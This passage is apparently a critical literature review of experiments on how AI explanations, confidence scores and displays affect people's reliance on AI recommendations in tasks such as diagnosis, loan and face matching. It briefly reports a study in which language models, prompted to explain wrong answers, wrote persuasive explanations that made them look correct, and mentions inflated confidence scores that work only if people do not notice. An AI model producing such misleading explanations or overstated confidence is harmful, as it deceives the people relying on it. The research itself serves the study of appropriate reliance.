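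### Quick answers and a hidden instruction

In the second round, Spillner and colleagues gave participants one explanation that contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, against both the facts and the AI's prediction. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. The researchers first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously, but then changed their minds.

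The instruction appeared with the easiest student of the 15. Everyone who was shown it had already given the right answer, and the AI had agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. Some may have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. The 87 percent is therefore an upper limit on how many people missed the instruction in this one case. It doesn't measure how carefully they read after the AI disagreed with them, when they spent nearly twice as long on the final answer.

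People who spent little time on the AI's output were no less accurate. Their final answers were right 75 percent of the time when they spent less than two seconds on it, 73 percent when they spent between two and 20 seconds, and 67 percent when they spent longer. The speed of the first answer made no clear difference either. Even first answers given within two seconds were right 65 percent of the time. Random clicking would have been right about half the time, so these participants were not clicking at random.

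These figures show that people can do the task reasonably well without reading the explanations, because two seconds is too short to read 270 words. They do not show that reading is useless, because people chose how long to look and took longer over harder cases. The reported results imply that final answers were right more than 80 percent of the time when the person and the AI initially agreed, but only about 55 percent when they disagreed. Slow answers include more of these disagreements, which lowers their accuracy even if reading helps. To measure the effect of reading, an experiment would have to vary the viewing time at random, for example by removing the explanation after three seconds for some people and after 30 seconds for others.

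Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 percent on the first answer to 72.3 percent on the final one. They would have done about as well by accepting every prediction from the AI, which was right 73 percent of the time.

### What predicted a change of mind

When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 43 percent of the time. Text and bar charts made switching much more likely, while the effect of highlights was not significant. For someone with no experience of AI, the estimates correspond to switching in roughly 36 percent of disagreements without an explanation and 79 percent with text. The odds ratio of 6.5 can make this roughly twofold increase look larger than it is. The intervals are so wide that the true effect of text could be much smaller.

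The text had less influence on people who had used AI before. For them, the same estimates imply a rise from about 31 to 45 percent. They may have been better at judging the text, or more sceptical of it.

Spillner and colleagues found that the odds of switching answers fell by 18 percent with each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer. This seems to conflict with the suggestion from their 2026 experiment that people who have already spent time on a case are more open to the AI's view. Time spent on the final answer did not significantly predict switching once the analysis accounted for the form of the explanation. The text may therefore have persuaded people through its length or fluency, whether or not they studied it.

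The extra time did not clearly lead to better decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 48 percent of cases where it was right and 34 percent where it was wrong. No form of explanation made them clearly better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result for explanations written by language models. Participants took much longer to answer after the most persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. They relied on the AI more when it gave explanations, largely because they followed more of its wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed.

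Small details in how an explanation is drawn may affect how people read it. *Perceived System Predictability* compares bar charts with heatmaps, which show the same importance scores as colours. The researchers suspect that heatmaps make people feel more strongly that they have learned something about the system, but could not tell whether that feeling is justified. Bars may also make the scores look too small. In earlier research on charts of averages, people judged values inside a bar more likely than values the same distance above its top edge. *Perceived System Predictability* recommends filling the rest of each bar with a second colour, which reduced this bias in another study.

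### Four icons on a watch

If people mostly don't read long explanations, designers can shorten them. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested shorter explanations with a simulated smartwatch. The 44 participants watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined they were wearing the camera. At the end of each video, an AI assistant recommended an action on a phone or watch, such as opening a running playlist, and participants accepted or dismissed it.

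Each participant used four displays, with ten videos for each. The first showed only the recommendation. The second added a scrollable paragraph of explanation. The third replaced the paragraph with four icons, each beside a few words, for the person's likely goal, their activity, a nearby object and the location. The fourth showed these icons automatically only when the system had low confidence in its recommendation, and otherwise hid them behind a button.

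| Display | Extra time before acting | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 4.6 seconds | −0.4 percentage points |
| Four icons | 1.9 seconds | +6.8 percentage points |
| Icons shown automatically only at low confidence | 2.7 seconds | +0.9 percentage points |

*Compared with the recommendation alone.*

People accepted significantly more recommendations with the permanent icons than with any other display, but the increase was small, at less than one extra acceptance per ten recommendations. They also took less time with the icons than with the paragraph, whereas in the student task the forms that took longest were the most persuasive. Viewing time is therefore a poor guide to how strongly an explanation will influence people.

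Participants found that the icons took less effort to read than the paragraph, but they tended to be less satisfied with them as explanations. In interviews, 30 of the 44 participants complained that the paragraph had too much text, yet 31 said it sounded like a person and was easy to understand. More than half had trouble with the icons or the connection between them. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort the button took.

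The experiment did not score people's choices as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether they decided better with the icons. The system had low confidence in half the recommendations, and human raters who checked a sample of videos had judged such recommendations less likely to be correct. If people accepted more of these too, the icons may have done harm, but Wang and colleagues report only the overall acceptance rate. They also warn that the added trust may come from the simplicity of the icons and not from understanding.

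### Gaze moves from the schedule to the reasons

Reading an AI's explanation also takes attention away from the case itself, leaving less time to check whether the facts support the explanation, unless the reader takes longer overall. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, recorded this with eye-tracking glasses at a German hospital. Their 16 participants were four nurses and 12 ward managers or deputies, who plan shifts as part of their job.

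The screen showed a schedule for 22 fictitious nurses and six suggested changes, such as giving someone a day off instead of an early shift. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. The order varied between participants.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
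| Median gaze share, suggestions and reasons | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Median gaze share, schedule | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Average dwell time, suggestions and reasons | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Average dwell time, schedule | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |

Both shifts in gaze share were statistically significant. The reasons changed where people looked but hardly affected how long they looked overall. Total viewing time, including a third area that listed breaches of the scheduling rules, averaged about 162 seconds in both conditions. Acceptance and confidence in the decisions also stayed almost the same.

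Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of shallow reading, in which the presence of a reason reassured people and they checked less themselves. The data also fit a more favourable interpretation, that the reasons made checking faster. Someone who knows that a change is meant to reduce overstaffing can go straight to the number of nurses on that shift and spend less time searching the schedule. To tell these interpretations apart, the researchers would have needed to include some bad suggestions and count how many of them people caught. They did not measure whether the accepted suggestions were good, so the study does not show whether the extra attention to the reasons improved the schedules.

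The reasons may also have changed which suggestions people accepted, even though the totals were similar. With 16 participants, the study could have detected only a large difference. Participants spoke more positively about the reasons than their behaviour would suggest. Eleven found them useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the suggestions. Three others had not noticed the reasons, although they were on the screen throughout.

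### Arguments drawn as graphs

Language models often justify an answer with a chain of steps, which is hard to follow in a long text. Wang, Ma and colleagues (*Graphionale*, 2026) tested whether a diagram makes the chain easier to check. Each box in the diagram contains a statement shortened to a few words, and lines show which statements support or contradict others. Users can expand or collapse branches and point at a box to read the full sentence. The comparison version presented the same statements as text, with headings and bullet points.

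Each of the 204 participants worked with one of the two versions on one of two kinds of task. The verbal tasks were logic puzzles, such as using a list of someone's other activities to work out when they could have visited a park. In the visual tasks, participants looked for the figure that completes a pattern of shapes. They answered each of 15 questions alone, studied the model's reasoning and then answered again. The reasoning led to one answer, which the screen did not display as a separate recommendation. This answer was wrong for five of the questions.

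On the verbal tasks, people took about as long with the diagram as with the text. They corrected the model's errors 13 percentage points more often with the diagram, but their responses did not improve significantly across right and wrong reasoning combined. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that also mattered in the experiments on delayed recommendations.

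On the visual tasks, people spent 28.2 seconds per question with the diagram and 36.7 seconds with the text. The share of decisions in which they accepted right reasoning or rejected wrong reasoning was 16.5 percentage points lower with the diagram. Decisions were better with the slower display here, but this does not prove that the extra time improved them. The study compares group averages and does not show whether people who took longer with the same version did better.

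Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well the diagram fits the task. In a logic puzzle, each box corresponds to a step that the user can check against the question. In a visual puzzle, the boxes describe shapes in words, so the user has to keep looking back at the picture to check them. Before the experiment, coders reviewed the diagrams and found that 8 percent of those for correct answers contained claims about visual details that they could not reliably verify. Many participants asked for marks on the pictures, including 27 percent of those who had the text version of the visual tasks.

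In both tasks, people preferred the format that led to worse decisions, as in the earlier experiment with similar meals and ingredient lists. With the verbal puzzles, they were less satisfied with the diagram than with the text, by 0.76 points, and found it more demanding. With the visual puzzles, they were more satisfied with the diagram, by 0.74 points, and found it more helpful and engaging.

### Six additions to a meal recommendation

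Explanations are one kind of information that can accompany a recommendation. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds, with 18 people in each group. Participants saw photographs of two meals and chose the better one for keeping blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone, then chose again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice after seeing one of the six kinds of information.

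One group read a short text about the nutrients in the meals. Another saw the foods in the photographs outlined and labelled. A third saw percentages for how confident the AI was and how likely the participant was to be right. A fourth had to enter such estimates themselves. A fifth saw questions to think about, and a sixth saw a bar chart comparing their own past accuracy with the AI's.

The suggestion alone improved accuracy only slightly. The published counts show that people were right 65 percent of the time before they saw it and 68 percent afterwards, while the AI was right 77.5 percent of the time. People were about as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong suggestion (46 percent) as from a wrong answer to a right suggestion (42 percent).

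It is less clear which additions helped. The article consistently reports a significant gain in accuracy from the confidence percentages. Statistical tests showed no significant gain from entering estimates or answering questions, although one passage of the discussion says that the questions improved accuracy. The bar chart had a borderline effect. The article contradicts itself about the two explanations. One passage reports a gain from the labelled photographs, while the abstract and discussion report a gain from the text and none from the photographs. The study therefore does not show whether words or pictures work better.

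Even the result for the confidence percentages is doubtful. The researchers estimated how likely each participant was to be right by giving a language model the person's earlier choices and the correct answer for the current pair. The percentage shown could therefore have hinted at the correct answer in a way no real system could. The experiment also had no group that simply looked at the same meals a third time, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think.

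Chen and colleagues did not measure viewing time, so the experiment cannot show whether people who looked longer decided better. They report that four of the additions increased "engagement", which they calculated from changes between the stages of the task, but the averages they give for those four groups fell, for example from 0.139 to 0.067 with the text explanation. They also used the logarithm of the number of words or items to estimate how much information each addition contained, but this does not measure how much of it people read. By this estimate, the questions contained the most information but did not significantly improve accuracy, while the confidence percentages were among the additions with the least information.

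The text group's rating rose from 5.1 to 5.8 on a scale where 1 meant "very complex" and 7 meant "very simple", so people found the AI simpler. The study's conclusion that text made the system seem more complex is based on reading the scale backwards. The first rating was about AI tools people had used before the experiment, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation.

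## Whether explanations help people reject wrong recommendations

An explanation can help people reject a wrong recommendation by exposing the fault in it. If an AI system diagnoses appendicitis because of pain in the lower right of the abdomen, a doctor who knows that the pain is on the left has a reason to reject the diagnosis. But an explanation can also make any recommendation more convincing, because giving reasons for a conclusion makes it sound better founded, and some symptoms usually support even a wrong diagnosis.

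Researchers can test whether explanations mainly expose faults or mainly persuade by comparing cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. People should follow fewer wrong recommendations and at least as many right ones if explanations mainly expose faults, but more of both if they mainly persuade. In signal detection theory, exposing faults raises sensitivity, while persuasion shifts the decision criterion towards accepting.

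Explanations can improve decisions on average without helping people reject more wrong recommendations. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 69.9 percent of right recommendations without explanations and 74.6 percent with them. They rejected 40.0 percent of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, not a significant difference. The share of appropriate responses still rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the version of the display.

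### Gains and losses in medical diagnosis

*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, measured both effects with 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some students saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short explanation listing symptoms and test results in its favour. More accurate answers earned students more money and increased a donation to charity.

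The researchers defined accuracy as the percentage a student gave to the correct diagnosis. The AI was right in about 73 percent of the 3,855 diagnoses. The abstract and introduction report that explanations raised students' accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The results section reports effects in the same directions, but their sizes are uncertain because the figures differ. Its main table shows a rise from 87.4 to 93.7 percent (6.3 points) and a fall from 14.3 to 9.4 percent (4.9 points), while the text beside it gives changes of 6.0 and 4.4 points.

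Explanations added to the harm from wrong recommendations, but most of the harm occurred without them. Students who had initially chosen the right diagnosis gave it a probability of about 80 percent on average. After a wrong recommendation, this fell to 36 percent without an explanation and 21 percent with one. Explanations helped most when a student had started with a wrong diagnosis and the AI was right. These students ended up giving the correct diagnosis a probability of 88 percent with an explanation and 75 percent without one.

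Khanna and colleagues also compared students' answers with the answers that probability theory would justify. If a student gives a diagnosis a probability *p*, and an AI system with accuracy *a* then recommends it, the new probability should be

*pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)/4]

Dividing by four spreads the AI's errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. If the AI is 73 percent accurate, a student who gives the recommended diagnosis a 40 percent chance before seeing the recommendation should raise that to 88 percent. The researchers also calculated what AI accuracy would have justified each student's actual answers. With explanations, this implied accuracy averaged 88 percent when the AI was right and 79 percent when it was wrong. If the same student assumed these accuracies, they would move from 40 percent to 95 and 91 percent, respectively.

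Without explanations, the implied accuracies were 84 and 76 percent, so students already gave the advice slightly too much weight. Explanations added about 4 points when the AI was right and 3 when it was wrong. The similar increases suggest that explanations mainly persuaded students to follow the advice.

The detailed results do not support the abstract's claim that explanations harmed uncertain students most. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in the least confident quarter of students, 7.8 points in the second most confident and 3.0 points in the most confident. The harm varied more with students' own skill. Accuracy fell by 10.0 points in the quarter with the most accurate first answers and by 2.6 points in the quarter with the least accurate, partly because weaker students' accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

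Some students saw probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommended one. When the AI was wrong, these students were more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, but explanations removed much of this advantage. Adding explanations lowered accuracy in these cases from 18.2 to 11.6 percent with probabilities and from 10.4 to 7.3 percent with a single diagnosis.

### How often the AI has to be right

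If explanations help when the AI is right and harm when it is wrong, their net effect for an AI with accuracy *a* is *a* times the gain minus (1 − *a*) times the loss. The table applies this formula to two of the pairs of figures that Khanna and colleagues report.

| AI accuracy | Net effect with a gain of 4.3 and a loss of 4.6 | Net effect with a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
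| 70% | +1.6 points | +2.9 points |
| 50% | −0.2 points | +0.7 points |

The gain and the loss from explanations cancel out at an accuracy of 52 percent with the first pair and 44 percent with the second. These calculations assume that both stay the same at every level of accuracy, which is unlikely. People who see a system fail often may give its reasons less weight, and a very accurate system may make only errors that are hard to spot.

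Khanna and colleagues recommend showing explanations only when the AI's confidence exceeds 85 percent. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for explaining every recommendation, but their other figures do not support the 3.8-point estimate. They assume that the AI exceeds the threshold in 45 percent of cases and is right in 91 percent of those, which means it is right in about 58 percent of the rest. Their 3.2-point estimate also assumes that explanations raise accuracy by 6.0 points when the AI is right and lower it by 4.4 points when it is wrong. On these figures, explanations would help on average even below the threshold, and restricting them would raise accuracy by only 2.3 points.

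### Why reasons persuade

Explanations may make a system seem more competent, or make people feel that it shares responsibility for the outcome. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined both possibilities in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. About half also saw which features had contributed to the recommendation. The model was originally 98 percent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time.

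On average, people switched from a wrong answer to a right recommendation 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong recommendation (a harmful switch) 1.0 times, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse. People who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted its competence equally and held it equally responsible. But they also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. In the researchers' model, the direct association between perceived transparency and harmful switches was −0.26 and the two indirect associations totaled +0.43, for an overall association of +0.17.

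This pattern fits the idea that explanations both expose faults and persuade, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the researchers randomised only the explanations and measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might later justify this by describing it as competent. The reported correlations imply that explanations led to about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones per person, but neither difference is statistically significant.

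Whether people are judging facts or quality may also affect how much reasons persuade them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people, including 72 experts, who screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named any criteria the proposal failed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations alone, or recommendations with written reasons.

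When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, people responded similarly whether or not they saw reasons for the recommendation. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when they saw reasons. The results were similar for experts and other screeners. Screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but the application gives them much less to check a judgement of quality.

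Mouse data also suggest that some people used the reasons to challenge the AI. On objective criteria, people who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal were more likely to override it, especially when the AI gave reasons. They may have found a fault in the recommendation as they examined it, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

In a later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues analysed 3,002 decisions. They found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people without it. Explanations did not improve decisions more than bare recommendations did, although people complied more with recommendations that were explained. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a 2026 revision of the paper, only bare recommendations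 improved decisions. Explanations led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but in both, explanations increased compliance without leading to better decisions than recommendations alone. In the revision, a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the panel's, so a screener who recognised the merit of an unusual proposal that the panel undervalued would have been counted as wrong.

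Explanations written by language models may be especially persuasive because a model can argue for almost any answer. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that when models were prompted to explain wrong answers, their explanations made those answers look correct to people. The models often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4's reasons were plausible text and did not reveal how it had reached its recommendation. A reader who finds no flaw in such reasons has therefore learned little about whether the recommendation is sound.

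Explanations may also make people more confident without improving their decisions. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI prediction, and then an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which ended at 48.8 percent. The effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions.

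### Explanations with something to check

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these displays gave people nothing to check. A list of symptoms that fit appendicitis may be true and still not show that another diagnosis fits better. In the student-dropout experiments by Spillner and colleagues, the explanation also listed only facts that supported the prediction. On this view, the experiments show the weakness of one-sided explanations, and people would catch more errors if they could compare the reasons with the case or with their own knowledge.

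Some evidence supports this reply. Chan found that explanations improved accuracy in loan decisions when participants knew something about the applicant that complemented the AI's reasons. In the logic puzzles, where people could check each step of the argument against the question, they corrected the model's errors more often with an argument diagram than with text. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites research in which explanations helped people decide what to delegate to an AI system when the explanations made clear how its reasoning differed from their own.

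Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, tested explanations that people could check against the case they were judging. Participants, mostly students, acted as recruiters for a car company and judged whether 16 applicants met a list of criteria. The supposed AI advice was wrong for a quarter of the applicants. In two experiments, a heatmap coloured the words in each résumé that most influenced the AI's advice. Participants had 60 seconds per résumé in the first experiment and no time limit in the second.

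The heatmaps made no significant difference, so the researchers tried a simpler display in a third experiment. It showed a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. This could make some errors obvious, such as when the AI called an applicant unsuitable even though every bar was green.

| Explanation tested | Participants | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Effect of explanation on the odds of a right decision when advice was wrong |
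|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 328 | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% | 1.26 times |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 143 | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 0.75 times |
| Bar for each criterion | 320 | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% | 1.07 times |

*Accuracy with advice combines people who saw explanations and people who did not. None of the effects in the last column is significant.*

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points compared with no advice, and no form of explanation reliably prevented this. The experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the bar charts. Given the margin of error, the charts could have lowered accuracy with wrong advice by up to about 6 points or raised it by up to 8.

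The bars did make people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong, but not when it was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars made errors easier to detect, so people felt surer about overriding them. But people did not override significantly more errors with the bars, so some of the added confidence may have been unfounded. The researchers also note that people use explanations more readily when these make deciding easier, and comparing several bars with a two-page résumé may take as much work as judging the applicant from scratch.

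*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four earlier experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a simple formula. One version of the formula used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the whole formula and its prediction, while others saw only the prediction.

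The formula has a visible fault, because it adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms even in an apartment with one bedroom. The researchers used this fault to design a test case that the model would overprice. Participants who saw the formula had the information needed to spot the fault, yet in the first two experiments they corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. They also made worse estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people without any model priced that apartment better than either group.

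Seeing how the model worked did not help people decide when to trust it. Those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model. On these apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions.

The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout. Anchoring was another possible cause, because participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who could see the formula guessed the prediction more accurately, so their guesses for the unusual apartment were higher and may have pulled up their own estimates. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, had no guessing step. People who saw the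 formula still corrected the inflated prices less than people who did not, so this kind of anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

Half the participants in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning led people to correct the model more, and the difference between those who saw the formula and those who did not was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as evidence of information overload. Another possible explanation is that the formula convinced people that the extra bathrooms were worth the money until the warning made them doubt it. In practice, a system could give such a warning only if it detected that the case was unusual.

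The third experiment, with 1,000 people, had a similar result without a warning. Participants estimated all the prices before they knew that a model would help them, and those who later saw its formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who did not. The researchers suggest that people noticed the strange layout while making their own estimates. Answering first did not protect people in Spillner and colleagues' 2026 student task, perhaps because nothing about the cases pointed to the AI's errors.

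The apartment experiments therefore weaken the defence of explanations without refuting it. Having something to check does not help people who do not look for a fault, but they can find one when something draws their attention back to the case. A display could do this by showing the evidence instead of the AI's reasons. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. These are correlations, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more likely to use the evidence.

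## Confidence scores and uncertainty displays

A confidence score is the AI system's estimate of the probability that its recommendation is right, usually displayed as a percentage. Users can see from a low score that a recommendation may be wrong, whereas with an explanation they have to find the fault themselves. If a system recommends "match" with a score of 95 percent for one pair of faces and 55 percent for another, the user can spend most of their time on the second pair.

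### Calibrated and overconfident scores

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right. For example, 80 percent of the recommendations with a score of 80 percent should be correct. Calibration alone does not make scores useful. A system that is right in 70 percent of cases and always displays 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help anyone tell which recommendations are more likely to be correct.

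Suppose a system makes recommendations in 100 yes-or-no cases, half with a score of 90 percent and half with a score of 60 percent. If the scores are calibrated, it is right in 45 of the first 50 cases and 30 of the second 50. A person working alone would be right in 70 percent of each group. Following every recommendation gives 75 correct decisions, while following only the higher-scored ones and deciding the rest alone gives 45 + 35 = 80. If the person also examines the lower-scored cases more carefully and gets 80 percent of them right, the total rises to 85.

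Suppose the system makes the same recommendations but displays scores of 95 and 80 percent. Someone who believes these overconfident scores will follow every recommendation and make 75 correct decisions. The scores still rank the cases correctly, so a person who learned that recommendations scored at 80 percent are correct only 60 percent of the time could again make at least 80 correct decisions.

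In a yes-or-no task, people do best to follow a recommendation when the system is more likely than they are to be right about that case. A confidence score can improve decisions only if the system is more likely to be right in some cases and the person in others. If the person in the example were right in only 55 percent of the doubtful cases, they would do best to follow every recommendation, and even perfectly calibrated scores would not change that.

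### More switching but no gain in accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with 72 online workers that ran into this limit. Participants did the same kind of income task as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, then chose between their own prediction and the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50 and 100 percent.

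People who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80 percent, while people without scores chose it about equally often at all confidence levels. The pattern was the same for participants who had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Those who saw scores evidently understood them and acted on them, but their final accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without scores.

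Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own and the model 75 percent, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band. When the model was unsure, the cases were hard for people too, so their own answers were no more likely to be right. When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so the scores could change few answers. Zhang and colleagues expected scores to help more where people and AI make mistakes on different cases. They tried to create this situation by hiding marital status from the model, but this made no significant difference. With only nine people in each of the eight versions of the experiment, they could easily have missed a moderate gain.

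### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested miscalibrated confidence scores with 126 people who judged where photographs of cities were taken. Participants chose one of three answers, saw the AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and answered again. The AI was right 70 percent of the time in every group, but its average confidence score differed between groups.

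| Average score displayed | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

People shown overconfident scores wrongly adopted the AI's advice 41 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people shown calibrated scores. Only about a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated scores noticed anything wrong with the scores.

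In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those shown miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem. People using the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of the right ones, so accuracy did not improve significantly. A warning that scores are too high may make people distrust the system in general if they can't tell how much to correct each score.

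People can learn this correction if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used only an AI system's confidence score to judge whether its answer was right, and were told the result after each of 50 trials. With overconfident scores, accuracy rose from 55 percent in the first ten trials to 87 percent in the last ten. With underconfident scores, it rose from 62 to 88 percent. In another group, which saw higher scores when the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent, but 44 percent of participants did not learn the reversed pattern.

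The conditions for learning were unusually good because the AI was wrong half the time, its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants had nothing else to consider. Loan officers would need to see many outcomes to learn how often recommendations with a score of 80 percent are right, and they often learn outcomes late or never.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites research in which presenting AI models as more confident than they were improved people's accuracy. This could happen when people reject too much good advice, because a higher score would make them more likely to accept it. The benefit would depend on people not discovering that the scores were inflated.

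### Confidence on an ultrasound screen

Displays often combine a confidence score with other elements. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied a tool that suggests diagnoses from ultrasound images of the bile ducts and nearby organs. The screen showed the suggestion, the system's confidence, its three most likely diagnoses, the part of the image it had relied on, and its estimate of the viewing angle. Eleven doctors diagnosed 150 images with and without the tool, in sessions four weeks apart.

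When the system's confidence was above 50 percent, the odds that a doctor's diagnosis matched the suggestion were 2.9 times as high as when it was lower. A correct viewing angle multiplied the odds by 1.35. The researchers judged confidence to be the most influential of the elements they compared because it had the smallest p-value, but a p-value does not measure the size of an effect. The reported odds ratio for a correctly placed attention area was much larger, at 13.0, but its published margin of error runs from 2.9 to 3.8, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

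A more basic problem is that the researchers did not vary the confidence score independently of the image. The system was probably more confident about clear images, which doctors would have diagnosed the same way without it. The doctors had also diagnosed the same images unaided, and comparing the two sets of diagnoses could have shown how often they already agreed with the system, but the analysis of the screen elements used only the assisted diagnoses. The study therefore shows a correlation between confidence and agreement, which is weaker evidence of an effect than the random assignment in the income experiment provides.

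The doctors' accuracy improved with the tool, but when its top suggestion was wrong, the odds that they gave the same wrong diagnosis were 3.9 times as high as without the tool. Wiratchawa and colleagues do not report whether a low confidence score made this less likely.

### Similarity ratings in face matching

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, varied the display in a face-matching task like the one in their experiments on requested advice. Seventy-five people judged 160 pairs of faces. They saw the system's verdict on every pair, and for half the pairs they also saw its rating of how similar the two faces were.

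A similarity rating contains information related to confidence, but it is not a confidence score. The threshold for a match was again 60 percent, so a rating of 62 percent meant a narrow match and a rating of 25 percent meant a clear mismatch. Users had to work out for themselves how far the rating was from the threshold.

Accuracy was 1.1 percentage points higher with the ratings, and the improvement came entirely from pairs on which the system was right. When the system was wrong, the researchers' estimates imply that an average participant was right about 70 percent of the time without the ratings and 64 percent with them. This difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that the ratings helped people catch errors. The ratings could have helped, because those for wrong verdicts tended to lie close to the threshold. Marking pairs near the threshold as "too close to call" might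 have made this warning easier to notice.

The ratings also made people more certain of their answers, measured on a scale from "guess" to "definite". Kokje and colleagues suggest that the extra number increased trust in the verdict without explaining it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. Explaining the reasons for the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

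Some displays give the system's overall accuracy instead of a score for each case. In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues told 94 people that the system was 95 percent accurate, 70 percent accurate, or nothing about its accuracy. Its real accuracy was always about 93 percent. People's performance did not differ significantly between the three versions. An overall figure may affect how much people trust a system, but they cannot use it to tell which verdicts to check.

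### Arrows, shades and traffic lights

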